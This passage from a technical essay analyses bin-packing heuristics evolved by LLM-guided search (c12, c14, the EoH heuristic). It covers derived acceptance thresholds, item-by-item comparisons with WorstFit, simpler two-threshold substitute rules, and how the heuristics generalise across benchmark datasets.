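| 70 | 50 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 85 | 65 | 1.90 | 2.40 |
| 100 (empty) | 80 | 1.79 | 2.29 |

The item goes into the bin with 21 left whether or not the score includes the bonus. If that bin is not there, the item goes into the bin with 85 left when the bonus is included, and into the bin with 40 left when it is not. If the bin with 85 left is missing too, the item goes into a new bin when the bonus is included, even though placing it in the bin with 40 left would leave exactly the amount of space that the middle term scores highest.

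For an item of size 20, an empty bin beats every old bin with 22 to 80 units left, because the middle term never exceeds √s/2, which is 2.24 for s = 20, and an empty bin scores 2.29. The bonus widens the range of leftovers for which an empty bin wins from 2–4 units to 2–60. The margin is only 0.05, and it vanishes for items of 17 or less, which can again go into some old bins that don't earn the bonus. For sizes 18 to 24, which make up about 9% of items, an empty bin beats every old bin that neither fits tightly nor earns the bonus.

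One consequence would be hard to guess from the code. If an item of size 20 has just opened a bin, that bin has exactly 80 units left, which is four times 20 but not more. A second item of size 20 therefore gets no bonus there and opens another bin, unless a different old bin scores higher. Algebra cannot show whether this is useful or a side effect that happened to survive the search. Finding out would take a run with the bonus removed, or with the condition changed to include 80.

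### When a number is missing from the code

The numbers 12.9, 2 and 12 and the expression s²/(c − s) do not appear in the EoH code, but they can all be derived from it. Herrmann and Pallez observe that c14's threshold, which they measured at about 20, is "not apparent anywhere in the code", and they count this in favour of their view that interpreting c14 was no different from interpreting a black box. But a threshold can be derivable from code that does not contain it as a number, so even an expert's failure to see a rule in the code does not show that only experiments can find it.

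Unlike a single measured threshold, a derived one also shows how the threshold depends on s and c. At capacity 200, an item of size 60 would have a threshold of 3,600/140, or 25.7, exactly double the value for an item of size 30 at capacity 100. We could not predict this from a measurement at one capacity alone, and using a single measured number for all item sizes would hide the rise from 8 to 36 between sizes 25 and 45.

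Still, the derivation does not overturn their verdict on the EoH heuristic. Their test was whether one could predict that the heuristic beats BestFit, and knowing the threshold is not enough for that, because the formula does not give the number of bins the rule saves. One could argue that refusing leftovers of 2 to 12 must help because small items are scarce, but that argument does not obviously apply to refusing 26 units for an item of size 40.

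The algebra that worked for EoH does not work for c14. It relied on an empty bin having one fixed score for each item size, but in c14 that score changes with the last old bin in the row. If c14 behaves as though it had a steady threshold, this must be partly because of how its earlier choices arranged the bins. Someone may find a way to derive those arrangements too, but Herrmann and Pallez instead ran c14 on 50,000 items and recorded where each one went.

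## Comparing decisions item by item with WorstFit

An item-by-item comparison runs a program as usual and records, for each arriving item, the bin the program chooses and the bin a simple rule would have chosen from the same array. The skeleton carries out only the program's choice, so both are applied to the same bins again when the next item arrives. Herrmann and Pallez compared c14 with WorstFit this way, using 50,000 items from c14's training distribution and bins of capacity 100.

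Romera-Paredes and colleagues had compared finished packings instead. Their supplement shows how BestFit and c13 packed one OR1 instance, with the bins sorted by remaining capacity. BestFit left several gaps slightly smaller than the smallest item. Such a picture can't show which decisions caused the difference, because the two rules no longer choose among the same bins once they place an item differently.

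Herrmann and Pallez compared c14 with WorstFit because line 4 of c14 tends to favour emptier bins, as WorstFit does among the old bins. The match still looks odd, because c14 always takes a perfect fit.

### The possible outcomes

| c14 chooses | WorstFit would choose | Can this happen? |
|---|---|---|
| an old bin | the same old bin | yes |
| an old bin | a different old bin | yes |
| a new bin | a new bin | yes, when no old bin has room |
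| a new bin | an old bin | yes |
| an old bin | a new bin | no, because WorstFit opens a new bin only when no old bin has room |

Herrmann and Pallez found that c14 and WorstFit usually chose the same bin when neither opened a new one. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit would have used an existing one.

Some of the agreement is automatic. When no old bin has room, every rule opens a new one, so we learn nothing about c14 from these items. If two old bins have room and c14 uses one of them, a random pick between the two would match WorstFit half the time. An agreement rate is therefore more informative when reported with the rate expected by chance.

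c14 and WorstFit also chose different old bins for more than one reason. If an item fits one bin perfectly and a roomier bin is available, c14 takes the perfect fit and WorstFit takes the roomier bin. The code shows that this happens whatever the order of the bins. Other disagreements come from line 4 and depend on the order. Counting the two kinds separately would show how often the neighbours change c14's choice among the old bins.

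### The leftovers that c14 refused

To understand why c14 opened so many bins, Herrmann and Pallez took every item that WorstFit would have put into an old bin and plotted the space that would have been left in that bin. The plot includes items for which c14 made the same choice. A plot of the disagreements alone could mislead, because if it showed only leftovers below 20, the reason might be that bins with more room were rarely available to WorstFit.

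Comparing c14's decisions with WorstFit's item by item revealed a threshold of about 20 that does not appear in c14's code. When WorstFit's choice would have left less room than that in the bin, c14 generally opened a new bin instead.

Herrmann and Pallez then summarised c14 as a rule with three steps:

1. If the item fits a bin perfectly, put it there.
2. Otherwise, if an old bin would have more than 20 units left, use WorstFit.
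3. Otherwise, open a new bin.

The code already implied the preference for perfect fits. The decisions that matched WorstFit support the second step, and the threshold came from the decisions that differed.

The threshold varies slightly between versions. With whole-number sizes, the rule in the paper accepts leftovers of 21 or more. In the July 2025 slides, Herrmann and Pallez give a version in words that starts at 22 and a one-line Python version that starts at 20. They also say in the paper that the summary "differs non negligibly" from c14's behaviour, unlike their account of c12.

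### Half of the threshold follows from the code

The threshold came from an experiment, but part of it also follows from c14's formula. The derivation below is not in Herrmann and Pallez's paper.

Suppose the item fits no bin perfectly. c14 can choose an old bin with r units left only if that bin scores at least as high as the first empty bin behind the old ones:

f(p) − f(r) ≥ f(q) − f(c)

Here f is the score after line 2, p is the remaining capacity of the bin just before the chosen one, and q is that of the last old bin with room. Moving terms gives

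f(p) + f(c) ≥ f(r) + f(q)

Now let m be the remaining capacity of the emptiest old bin, the one WorstFit would choose. Since f falls as a bin's remaining capacity grows, f(r) and f(q) are both at least f(m). And since no bin fits perfectly, p is at least s + 1, so f(p) is at most f(s + 1). c14 can therefore use an old bin only if

2f(m) ≤ f(s + 1) + f(c)

If the emptiest old bin fails this condition, c14 opens a new bin, no matter how the old bins are ordered. (The slight rise of f for nearly empty bins makes no difference, because every bin that fails the condition is much fuller than that.)

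Keeping only the main term of f gives a simple approximation. The emptiest bin must have a leftover of at least about

(1 − 1/√2)(c − s), or 0.29(c − s)

The full formula gives these ranges for capacity 100:

| Item size | c14 always opens a new bin if WorstFit's leftover would be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 to 22 |
| 30 | 1 to 20 |
| 40 | 1 to 17 |
| 50 | 1 to 14 |
| 60 | 1 to 11 |

The measured value of about 20 is close to the limits for items of size 30 and 40. The missing number therefore makes Herrmann and Pallez's argument that c14 was no easier to interpret than a black box seem stronger than it is. But their experiment came first, and without its result there would have been little reason to look for this inequality.

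The table also shows that no single threshold is right for every item size. For items of size 20, the summary allows leftovers of 21 and 22, which c14 never leaves. For items of size 50, the summary can be too strict. If two old bins have 51 and 65 units left, in that order, c14 puts the item into the second and leaves 15, while the summary would open a new bin.

The derivation covers only refusals. When the leftover is above the limit, c14 can use an old bin, but whether it does depends on the neighbouring bins. Suppose an item of size 30 arrives and there are two old bins in a row, with the emptier one last. If the item would leave 1 unit in the fuller bin, c14 uses the emptier bin when the leftover there would be at least 21. If it would leave 10 units in the fuller bin, the emptier one needs a leftover of at least 27, and if it would leave 20, at least 34. A measured threshold near 20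 therefore suggests that, in c14's own runs, a roomy bin often has a nearly full bin just before it. Recording the neighbouring bins along with each choice would test this.

### Where the summary fails

The earlier example with three bin orders is a simple test of the summary. The item has size 30, and the old bins have 80, 60 and 40 units left. The emptiest bin would still have 50 units left after taking the item, far above the threshold, so the summary predicts that c14 will choose it in every order. c14 chooses it in only one of the three orders, and in two of all six possible orders.

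A rule can do this badly on constructed examples and still describe most of a real run, because c14's choices determine which bin orders occur. New bins always open at the end of the row, and bins further forward have had more time to fill up. It is therefore plausible to see an array such as 35, 34, 36, 80, with several nearly full bins followed by one that opened recently. For an item of size 30, c14 chooses the last bin, as the summary predicts. If the same roomy bin is at the front, in the order 80, 35, 34, 36, c14 opens a new bin and the summary is wrong. The runs may produce mostly arrays of the first type, in which case the summary will fit them well. Recording the position of the emptiest bin for each item would test this guess.

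The summary also fails in situations that occur in every run. Suppose the first item has size 30 and the second has size 40. The second would leave 30 units in the first item's bin, so according to the summary it should go there. But c14 opens a new bin, because it gives the first item's bin a negative score and the empty bin behind it a score of about 19. The first item's bin scores low because there is no fuller bin before it to raise its score. The summary is wrong in the same way whenever the first two items add up to less than 80, unless the first item is only a few units in size.

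Such early mistakes hardly affect the average over a run of 50,000 items. They matter more in a run of 50 items, where early choices make up a larger share of the total. A high agreement rate over a long run is therefore weak evidence that the summary predicts the choices in a short one.

### How the choice of rule affects what shows up

WorstFit was a useful comparison partly because c14's threshold concerns the emptiest old bin. The threshold would have been much harder to see in a comparison with BestFit.

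Suppose the item has size 30, as before, and there are two old bins. If they have 35 and 80 left, in that order, c14 uses the second one. If they have 35 and 45 left, c14 opens a new bin. BestFit would choose the bin with 35 left in both cases, leaving 5 each time, so its leftover can't explain the difference. WorstFit would leave 50 in the first case and 15 in the second, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

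So a plot without a clear threshold may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong rule for comparison. Herrmann and Pallez present only their successful experiments, which makes their paper easier to follow but leaves out which other rules they tried and how badly those matched. That information could help someone studying another evolved program. It would also help readers judge the summary, since a pattern found after many attempts needs a fresh test more than one predicted in advance.

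### Other capacities and distributions

Herrmann and Pallez measured the threshold at one capacity and for one distribution of item sizes. The derived limit depends on the capacity and the size of the current item, which suggests that the threshold should change with both. At capacity 200, an item of size 60 should have a limit of about 41, roughly twice the limit for an item of size 30 at capacity 100.

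In their slides, Herrmann and Pallez adjust the threshold differently. They note that 8.4% of the items in c14's training distribution are smaller than 20. For other Weibull distributions, they set the threshold of their simplified rule so that 8.4% of the items are smaller than it. This is a sensible way to design a new rule, because a gap is hard to fill when few items are small enough for it. But c14 doesn't adjust its threshold this way, because its code has no information about the distribution.

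The two approaches agree at c14's original settings but differ elsewhere. If the Weibull scale falls from 45 to 30 and the capacity stays at 100, the 8.4% rule lowers the threshold to about 13. But for an item of size 27, about the average in the new distribution, c14 still refuses any leftover from 1 to 20 when it is the largest that any old bin would have. An item-by-item comparison on the new distribution should show this difference. Sim and colleagues have already run c14 on many other instances for *Beyond the Hype* (2025), using the skeleton from FunSearch's published notebook, so the comparison would mainly require some extra recording.

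### Shuffling the bins

The 50,000-item run is observational because it records only what c14 did with the bins as its earlier choices had arranged them. Finding out how much that arrangement matters requires changing it and keeping everything else the same.

The slides by Herrmann and Pallez include a test of this kind, which compares c14_shuffle with c14 and BestFit on 1,000 Weibull instances. If c14 depends on a useful arrangement of the bins, shuffling them should make it use more bins. If the effects of the order average out over a run, c14 and c14_shuffle should perform about equally well.

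The meaning of such a test's result depends on which bins are shuffled. Early in a run of 5,000 items there are thousands of empty bins, so if the shuffle includes them, almost every old bin ends up between two empty ones. The old bin then scores f(c) − f(r), which is negative unless the bin is nearly empty, and the empty bin behind it scores f(r) − f(c), which is positive. c14 would open a new bin for almost every item without a perfect fit, much like the very bad two-part rule that its first lines would produce on their own. A poor result would then show only that the empty bins need to stay at the end.

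Shuffling only the old bins avoids this problem. The limits in the table above hold for every order of the old bins, so any change in performance must come from the choices that depend on the neighbours.

Shuffling throughout a run also has a cumulative effect, since one changed placement alters the bins for every later item. To measure the direct effect, a researcher could save arrays from an ordinary run, shuffle the old bins in a copy of each, and run c14 on the copies. The constructed examples prove that the order can matter, and the share of items that would go to a different bin shows how often it does in arrays that c14 produces.

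### A stronger test of the summary

Herrmann and Pallez built their summary from the same run whose choices it describes. A stronger test would use new data and proceed in three steps:

1. Fix the summary before generating any new items. The one-line Python version from the slides would serve well, since it settles whether leftovers of 20 and 21 count.
2. Run c14 on new instances and have the summary predict each choice. Romera-Paredes and colleagues rounded their Weibull samples to whole numbers and clipped them at 100, and the new instances should follow the same recipe. The score should leave out items for which no old bin has room and count perfect fits separately.
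3. Let c14 and the summary each pack the same new items independently, and compare the number of bins and the gaps they leave.

Plain WorstFit is a useful baseline for the second step, because the perfect-fit rule and the threshold should both improve on its predictions. Repeating the step with arrays that c14 did not create, such as those from a BestFit run, would also be useful. If the summary predicts c14 well in its own runs and badly in the others, its accuracy depends on how c14 arranges its bins. This step would directly test the standard that Herrmann and Pallez take from Kim and colleagues, at least for individual choices, because someone who knows the three-step summary can predict a choice quickly and the score measures how often such predictions are correct.

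The third step is necessary because even a high score in the second doesn't determine the total number of bins. On 5,000 Weibull items, the FunSearch heuristic uses about 66 fewer bins than BestFit. A summary that predicts 98% of the choices correctly gets 100 of the 5,000 wrong. Those mistakes could add more than 66 bins, or none if the alternative bins were just as good. Two rules can also use the same number of bins while making quite different choices.

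Herrmann and Pallez packed items using only ab-WorstFit, their name for a heuristic closely related to the summary, and it used slightly fewer bins than c14.

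## Replacing the program with a simpler rule

One way to test an explanation of a program is to write a new rule that contains only what the explanation covers, then pack the same items with it. If the rule uses more bins than the program, the explanation has left out something that matters. If it uses as few, the program's performance didn't depend on the parts left out. This test compares only the final number of bins, not the individual packing choices.

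Herrmann and Pallez first ran it with a near copy of c12, then with a two-threshold rule meant to capture what c12, c14 and the EoH heuristic have in common.

### A smoother c12

The near copy keeps c12's three zones but removes the ties, so in the tight zone it always picks the bin with the smallest leftover.

Herrmann and Pallez compared the two on 1,000 lists of 500 items from c12's own distribution. They used the same number of bins on 68.8% of the lists and differed by exactly one bin on the rest. That difference is small compared with c12's advantage over BestFit. BestFit uses roughly 210 bins on a list of this length, and c12 uses about 2.0% fewer, a saving of about four bins.

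This test was easy to pass because the three zones already follow from the code. It was needed only to check whether the ties affect the total, and they hardly do. The same test is more informative for c14, whose last line is hard to analyze by hand.

### Two thresholds and a baseline

The general version has two thresholds, A and B, and handles each item as follows:

```
if an old bin would have a leftover of at most A:
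    use the one with the smallest leftover
else if an old bin would have a leftover of more than B:
    choose among those bins with a baseline rule
else:
    open a new bin
```

Herrmann and Pallez's AB-heuristics use FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit as the baseline rule, and the three versions are called ab-FirstFit, ab-BestFit and ab-WorstFit. The smoothed c12 is ab-FirstFit with A = 7 and B = 21. The three-step summary of c14 is close to ab-WorstFit with A = 0 and B at the measured threshold of about 20. The EoH heuristic fits the scheme less well because the gaps it rejects depend on the size of the item, while B is the same for all items.

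Here is a constructed example with bins of capacity 150, A = 5 and B = 24. Items of size 93, 77 and 75 arrive first, and since no two of them fit in the same bin, each goes into its own bin. Then an item of size 50 arrives.

| Bin | Remaining capacity | Leftover | ab-FirstFit | c12's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 7 | refuses | 1 |
| 2 | 73 | 23 | refuses | 0.99 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | accepts | 0.99 |
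| empty | 150 | 100 | only if no old bin qualifies | 0.99 |

ab-FirstFit puts the item into bin 3, while c12 and BestFit both put it into bin 1. Bin 1 would then have 7 units left, which no later item can fill. Bin 3 has 25 left, which is still enough for items of size 20 to 25, or about 7% of arrivals.

The printed listing of ab-WorstFit gives refused bins a score of 0 and roomy bins a negative score, so it would choose the bins it should avoid. Anyone repeating the experiments should write the rule from its description instead. The one-line Python version of c14's summary in the July 2025 slides by Herrmann and Pallez ranks the bins correctly, with a perfect fit highest, then roomy old bins, then an empty bin, then the refused ones.

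### The grid search

To choose A and B, Herrmann and Pallez tried many pairs of values on 100 lists from each distribution and compared the totals with BestFit's. The lists had 500 items in the uniform case and 5,000 in the Weibull case. These were the best pairs and their average savings:

| Item sizes | Rule | A | B | Fewer bins than BestFit | Fewer bins than the evolved programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
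| Uniform(20, 100) | ab-FirstFit | 5 | 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% (c12) |
| Weibull(3.0, 45) | ab-WorstFit | 1 | 21 | 3.39% | 0.12% (c14), 0.15% (EoH heuristic) |

The figures for the uniform case are uncertain because they differ between versions of the paper. Another version, with the same thresholds, puts the saving over BestFit at 2.1% for ab-FirstFit and 2.0% for c12. On a list of 500 items, ab-FirstFit's lead over c12 is about one and a half bins by the first set of figures and about a fifth of a bin by the second. In the Weibull case, the versions agree closely, and the simple rule leads c14 by two or three bins out of about 2,000. The safest conclusion is that the simple rule at least matches the evolved programs on the distributions they evolved for.

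Picking the best pair from a grid also slightly inflates its score if the same lists are used for both selection and scoring. The effect is probably limited, because several other pairs did almost as well. For uniform distributions, the slides by Herrmann and Pallez replace the search with formulas based on the smallest item size x: A = x/3 and B = x + 1. For x = 20, these give about 7 and 21, almost exactly the boundaries in c12.

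The best A is above zero, even though a gap of 5 is as useless as a gap of 15 when the smallest item has size 20. Requiring perfect fits would leave bins open for a long time. In the uniform case, the next item has a one in 81 chance of exactly filling a bin with 60 units left. With A = 5, any of six sizes will do, so the rule closes the bin sooner and wastes at most 5 units.

Earlier work supports this explanation. *CHAMP* (Asta, Özcan and Parkes, 2016) continued the work on evolved score tables that Özcan and Parkes began in 2011. In one table, for bins of capacity 20 and items of size 5 to 10, the search had ruled out most but not all placements that leave an unusable gap. When the researchers ruled out the rest by hand, the table did much worse.

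The best A is lower for the Weibull lists, perhaps because they are ten times as long. Over a longer list, the rule can build up a more varied set of open bins, so perfect fits should be more common. A grid search on Weibull lists of 500 items would show whether the best A depends on length.

Herrmann and Pallez report that this tuning takes a few minutes on a laptop, whereas the evolved programs required many thousands or millions of language-model queries. On the two distributions in the table, both sides had been fitted to the data, so neither has an obvious advantage. On other distributions, however, Herrmann and Pallez chose A, B and the baseline rule again for each one but left c12, c14 and the EoH heuristic unchanged. A win for the two-threshold rule there shows that its form is easy to adapt, but not that it would beat an evolved program with retuned constants.

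### Why refusing gaps saves bins

Herrmann and Pallez give two reasons for the gain over BestFit: the lists are long, and small items are rare or absent.

List length matters because refusing a gap often means opening a new bin now so that later items can fill the old one better, and a short list may end before those items arrive. In tests on 1,000 uniform lists per length, BestFit used fewer bins on average than c12 on lists of fewer than about 90 items. c14 did even worse on short Weibull lists.

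A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose c12 saves a constant amount per item but loses a fixed amount to half-empty bins at the end of the list. Its saving of four bins at 500 items and none at 90 then implies that it saves about one bin per hundred items, minus a fixed loss of just under one bin. For a list of 120 items, this predicts a net saving of 0.3 bins, close to the quarter of a bin in the OR1 results of Romera-Paredes and colleagues.

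Asta and colleagues had already described this dependence on length, which they call a "horizon effect". For bins of capacity 9 and items of size 1 to 9, they wrote a rule by hand that closes a bin only when it is completely full. Its packings approached 100% full as the number of items grew towards ten million. On lists of 50 items, FirstFit and BestFit beat the best tables that their genetic algorithm had evolved.

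The evidence for the second reason, the lack of small items, is less direct. The uniform case has no items smaller than 20, and only 8.4% of the Weibull items are that small. Because small items are scarce in both distributions, comparing them doesn't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding small gaps. Measuring that would require varying the share of small items while keeping the lists the same length.

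A lack of small items can explain why these particular gaps waste space, but BestFit can also be far from optimal when small items are common. *On the Sum-of-Squares Algorithm for Bin Packing* (Csirik, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, expanded from a 2000 conference paper) discusses bins of capacity 11 with items of size 1 to 8, all equally likely. One item in eight has size 1 and could go into any gap. Even so, an earlier proof cited in the paper shows that BestFit's expected waste grows in proportion to the number of items. The paper's own rule keeps expected waste below a fixed limit.

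### Lists on which the rule fails

Refusing to leave certain gaps wastes space when later items would have filled them. Herrmann and Pallez illustrate this with a list in which every item is smaller than B. The rule fills each bin until about B units are left, then starts another, although the old bin still has plenty of room. Each bin ends up holding about c − B units instead of c, so the rule uses about c/(c − B) times as many bins as necessary.

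With c = 150, A = 5 and B = 24, the formula gives 1.19. Items of size 1 show it at work. The rule keeps adding them until 25 units are left, and then stops, because one more would leave 24. Every bin stays at 125, and the list takes 1.2 times the optimal number of bins. (The small difference from the formula comes from whole-number sizes.)

The rule can do worse than this ratio, although Herrmann and Pallez write that performance can degrade to "as much as" it, which makes it sound like a limit. Suppose every item has size 65. The first leaves 85 units in its bin, and a second would leave 20, which is between A and B. The rule therefore gives each item its own bin and uses twice the optimal number of bins, whereas BestFit packs the items in pairs. c12 has the same flaw as the rule, because it also rules out a leftover of 20.

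They also connect the ratio with short lists, but in both examples a longer list doesn't help, because the larger items that would justify keeping a bin open, or the right partners for the items already packed, never arrive. Such lists are practically impossible under the two distributions in the grid search, which is why the averages look so good. Anyone using the rule on real data would have to consider how likely such lists are in that data.

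### Equal totals from different decisions

The results for ab-WorstFit show that a simpler rule can match c14. The rule accepts very tight fits, refuses medium gaps and otherwise uses the emptiest old bin. It doesn't look at neighbouring bins, so the most puzzling part of c14 is unnecessary for good results on this distribution.

It doesn't follow that c14 works like ab-WorstFit. In the five-item example at the start, BestFit and WorstFit placed two items in different bins, yet both used three bins in total. An average over 100 lists hides even more differences, because one rule can do better on some lists and worse on others.

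c14 and its substitute pack even a very simple list differently. For 100 items of size 20 and bins of capacity 100, the optimum is 20 bins, and BestFit reaches it. ab-WorstFit with A = 1 and B = 21 uses 34 bins, because it puts three items into each and does not add a fourth, which would leave a gap of 20. c14 uses 100 bins, one per item. After the first item, the used bin has 80 units left, and the score f from c14's second line is 36.8 for that bin and 26.3 for an empty one. The last line of the code then gives the empty bin behind the used one a score of 10.5, and no used bin scores above zero, so the second item goes into the empty bin. The same happens for every later item as long as empty bins remain.

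ab-WorstFit and c14 also perform differently on short lists of items drawn from the ordinary Weibull distribution. Herrmann and Pallez found that ab-WorstFit reaches good performance after far fewer items than c14. The earlier example of a 30 followed by a 40 suggests why, since c14 opens a second bin while ab-WorstFit puts the two items together.

So the substitution test identifies a principle that is sufficient for the performance, but the differences show that c14 applies it in its own way, if at all. This matters little to someone who only wants a good packing rule, because ab-WorstFit is easier to understand and works at least as well. But ab-WorstFit isn't a reliable guide to what c14 itself will do, which someone may need to predict if c14 already runs in a data centre.

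### Did the search contribute an idea?

Herrmann and Pallez call an idea scientifically interesting if it gives insight into why a method works, people can communicate it without the code, and it can guide new methods beyond the original setting. By this standard, they argue, the evolved programs contributed empirical optimization rather than a new concept. The useful patterns were not explicit in the code, and people had to find them by studying how the programs behaved. Herrmann and Pallez also looked through the papers citing FunSearch and found none that builds on its bin-packing heuristics.

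The argument works better for c14 than for c12. It took experiments to notice c14's threshold, but c12 has both of its thresholds written in its code and is almost a member of the AB family already. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had also already described the general strategy and the reason for it. Herrmann and Pallez still made a substantial contribution by adding the exact form of the rule, the two adjustable thresholds, and the evidence that a rule this simple is enough.

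Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing in advance that something better than BestFit existed may have helped them find it, but they regard this as informed exploration rather than insight supplied by the programs. They also acknowledge that their study resembles the process the FunSearch team had proposed, in which the search produces a solution and researchers examine it for interesting features. The lack of follow-up work is weak evidence either way. Herrmann and Pallez suspect that few people consider these distributions important, and if so, few would build on the heuristics even if they contained a good idea.

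Older research weakens both sides' case on whether the idea was new. Herrmann and Pallez report finding no earlier research on online bin packing with uniform item sizes and a positive minimum. But Özcan and Parkes studied such distributions in 2011, and Asta and colleagues used exactly c12's setting in 2016, with sizes from 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150. Their genetic algorithm, without a language model, evolved a table that filled bins to 97.88% on average, compared with 95.82% for BestFit. That is about 2.1% fewer bins, similar to c12's saving, although their lists had 100,000 items.

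Asta and colleagues also tried tables with only two possible scores, so the rule can only accept or refuse each gap and then take the first acceptable bin. These tables reached 97.63%, which keeps almost nine-tenths of the gain over BestFit. The part of the principle that produces most of the gain was therefore present in those tables seven years before FunSearch, but nobody had reduced it to two thresholds. A full table for this setting has more than 5,000 entries, and they thought a neat formula was unlikely to represent the structure of their best tables, though they allowed that neater tables might perform well too.

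An older rule, analyzed by Csirik and colleagues, counts how many open bins are filled to each level and places every item so that the sum of the squares of these counts is as small as possible. This keeps too many bins from accumulating at any one level. For any distribution over whole-number sizes, including the rounded Weibull sizes, a variant that learns the distribution as it goes has an expected waste within order √n of the optimum for n items. The guarantee concerns growth with n, so only a direct comparison could show which method uses fewer bins on 5,000 items. FunSearch could not have found the original rule exactly, because its skeleton hides the bins without room for the current item, and the rule has to count some of those.

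So c12 and c14 were not the first evidence that a tailored rule can beat BestFit on such distributions. But they led Herrmann and Pallez to a simpler rule that no one had written down from the earlier tables and theorems. In their slides, the two researchers ask whether two for-loops, one for each threshold, could replace the whole evolutionary search. For these distributions the loops can, but only after someone has worked out that the rule should have two thresholds.

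## Testing the programs on instances they were not evolved for

The simpler rules matched the evolved programs on items from the training distributions. An evolved program can lose its advantage on other data for two reasons. It may have exploited quirks of the few instances in its training set, which testing on new instances of the same kind would reveal. Or it may work well on that kind of instance but fail when the item sizes, bin capacity or list length change.

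### New instances of the same kind

Namvar, Gallego and colleagues (2026) give an example of the first problem in *Exploring the Viability of Automated Heuristic Design for 5G LDPC Decoding*. They used a FunSearch-style loop to evolve one function of the decoder that corrects transmission errors in data received over 5G mobile networks. They scored every candidate on the same batch of simulated data blocks. The best one decoded two more blocks than the two standard functions, but this advantage disappeared when they repeated the comparison on independently drawn blocks.

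The scoring rule made such a result likely. The penalty was ten million points for each undecoded block and one point for each decoder iteration, so a couple of borderline blocks could decide which program survived. Namvar and colleagues explain that a fixed batch makes scores less noisy, which helps the search, but also favours programs that exploit the batch. They suggest changing the blocks periodically, adding a validation set, or restricting what the language model may edit.

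The bin-packing programs c12 and c14 kept their leads over BestFit on new lists that Herrmann and Pallez drew from the training distributions. c14's five training lists contain 25,000 items in total, which probably left few quirks to exploit. If c14 fails on other lists, the cause should be that they are a different kind of instance.

### Twelve datasets

For *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart ran ten heuristics on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Bin capacities range from 50 to 1.5 million, and the instances have between 27 and a million items. Some of the datasets were made for offline packing and list the items in the order of an optimal solution, so the researchers shuffled those items.

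Five of the heuristics are hand-made: FirstFit, BestFit, WorstFit, NextFit (which keeps only one bin open) and AlmostWorstFit (which prefers the second-emptiest bin). The evolved ones are c12, c14, the EoH heuristic, FS2 and EoC. FS2 is the commented program from the main text of the FunSearch paper, and EoC comes from a version of EoH that evolves code without descriptions in words.

The study measures average excess bins, Falkenauer fitness, and the share of instances on which a heuristic uses the fewest bins, counting ties. Falkenauer fitness raises each bin's fill level to a power before averaging, so a few very full bins score higher than many equally filled ones.

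BestFit ranks first, using on average 5.85% more bins than the lower bound, and c14 ranks last, using 113.21% more. One passage of the paper calls these figures sums over the datasets, but BestFit's 5.85% is smaller than its 9.6% excess on the Schwerin-1 dataset alone, so they must be averages, as the paper's conclusion calls them. It is less clear whether each dataset or each instance counts equally, which matters because one randomly generated dataset contains 3,840 of the instances and another dataset only ten.

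c12 ranks second, although it wins no dataset outright. The EoH heuristic ranks eighth according to the conclusion, while an earlier passage gives that place to FS2. BestFit is best or tied for best on ten datasets, and the other two go to FS2 and EoC. c14 is the worst on every dataset and wins one instance out of 6,064. One of those datasets has Weibull item sizes and bins of capacity 100, like c14's training data, but with different Weibull parameters.

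The measures can rank the heuristics differently. On Schwerin-1, the EoH heuristic is best or tied for best on 81% of the instances, yet its average excess of 10.3% is higher than BestFit's. The instances have 100 items of sizes 150 to 200 and bins of capacity 1,000, so the EoH heuristic uses only about one more bin than BestFit for every eight instances.

### Why c14 does so badly

A benchmark like this shows where a program fails but not why, because it records only totals. For the Schwerin instances, however, the reason follows from c14's formula, although this calculation is not in the paper.

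When no bin fits the item perfectly, c14 can use an old bin only under the condition derived in the comparison with WorstFit. With just the main term of f, that condition becomes

(amount in the bin before it)² ≥ (amount in the bin itself)² + (amount in the last old bin)²

At first, every old bin holds one item of size 150 to 200. The left side is then at most 200², or 40,000, and the right side is at least 150² + 150², or 45,000. So the condition fails and c14 opens a new bin, which again holds one item. No item fits an old bin perfectly either, because each has at least 800 units left. The smaller terms of f don't change the outcome. c14 uses a separate bin for practically every item, which comes to about 100 bins for items that would fill 17.5.

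That is an excess of about 470%. The second Schwerin dataset has the same sizes and 120 items per list, so the same argument applies. If all 12 datasets count equally, these two would contribute about 78 of the 113 percentage points in c14's average.

More generally, c14 needs items of quite different sizes. If the largest item is less than about 1.4 times the smallest, c14 never starts putting items together in bins unless a perfect fit turns up. The middle 80% of items range in size from 21 to 59 in its training distribution, but only from 54 to 84 in a Weibull distribution with shape 7 and scale 75. Herrmann and Pallez tested c14 on that Weibull distribution, and its results were too poor to fit on their graph. The 1.4 threshold doesn't fully account for this result, because some pairs of items still differ by more than that factor, but it suggests that c14 may perform poorly on narrow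 distributions. A direct test would keep the bin capacity and average item size fixed and vary only the spread of sizes.

### Two verdicts on c12

Sim and colleagues conclude that the evolved heuristics mostly fail to generalise, with c12 as an exception. Herrmann and Pallez conclude that c12 is not robust to changes in the distribution either, and cite Sim and colleagues as having shown in detail that evolved heuristics lack this robustness. Looking at the datasets makes the two conclusions easier to reconcile.

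The thresholds in c12 are fixed at 7 and 21 units. In nine of the 12 datasets, the capacity is at least 1,000, so 21 units are at most about 2% of a bin. Few placements leave so little room, and otherwise c12 takes the first old bin that fits, so it behaves almost like FirstFit. Its good rank on these datasets shows that the thresholds do no harm there, but is little evidence of whether they help.

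Doubling every item size and the capacity in the problem c12 was evolved for only changes the units, and BestFit makes the same choices. But c12 now accepts leftovers of 22 to 38, which are too small for any item, since the smallest has size 40. If we multiply by ten instead, c12 refuses leftovers of 10 and 20 but accepts 30, although no item fits in any of them.

Herrmann and Pallez, by contrast, compared c12 with AB-heuristics that they had retuned for each distribution. This was a harder test than the benchmark, where c12 could rank well by outperforming only other fixed rules. The researchers chose the distributions by changing parameters step by step and don't present them as a systematic survey.

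Both verdicts can therefore be right. The benchmark's randomly generated instances could test this explanation, because their capacities run from 50 to 1,000. If it is correct, c12's results should approach FirstFit's at the largest capacities. c12 should also waste a lot of space on lists of small items at the smallest capacities, where a gap of 21 is up to two-fifths of a bin.

### Retuning the constants

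Sim and colleagues also tested whether better constants would help. They used irace, a tool that searches for good parameter values, with 5,000 evaluations per heuristic and five new instances from the heuristic's own training distribution. For EoC, they tried every setting and found no improvement. Retuning changed little over the whole benchmark. The average excess improved by 0.9% for c14 but worsened by 1.0% for the EoH heuristic and 2.5% for c12.

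The results on the training distributions are more informative. These are excess bins in percent:

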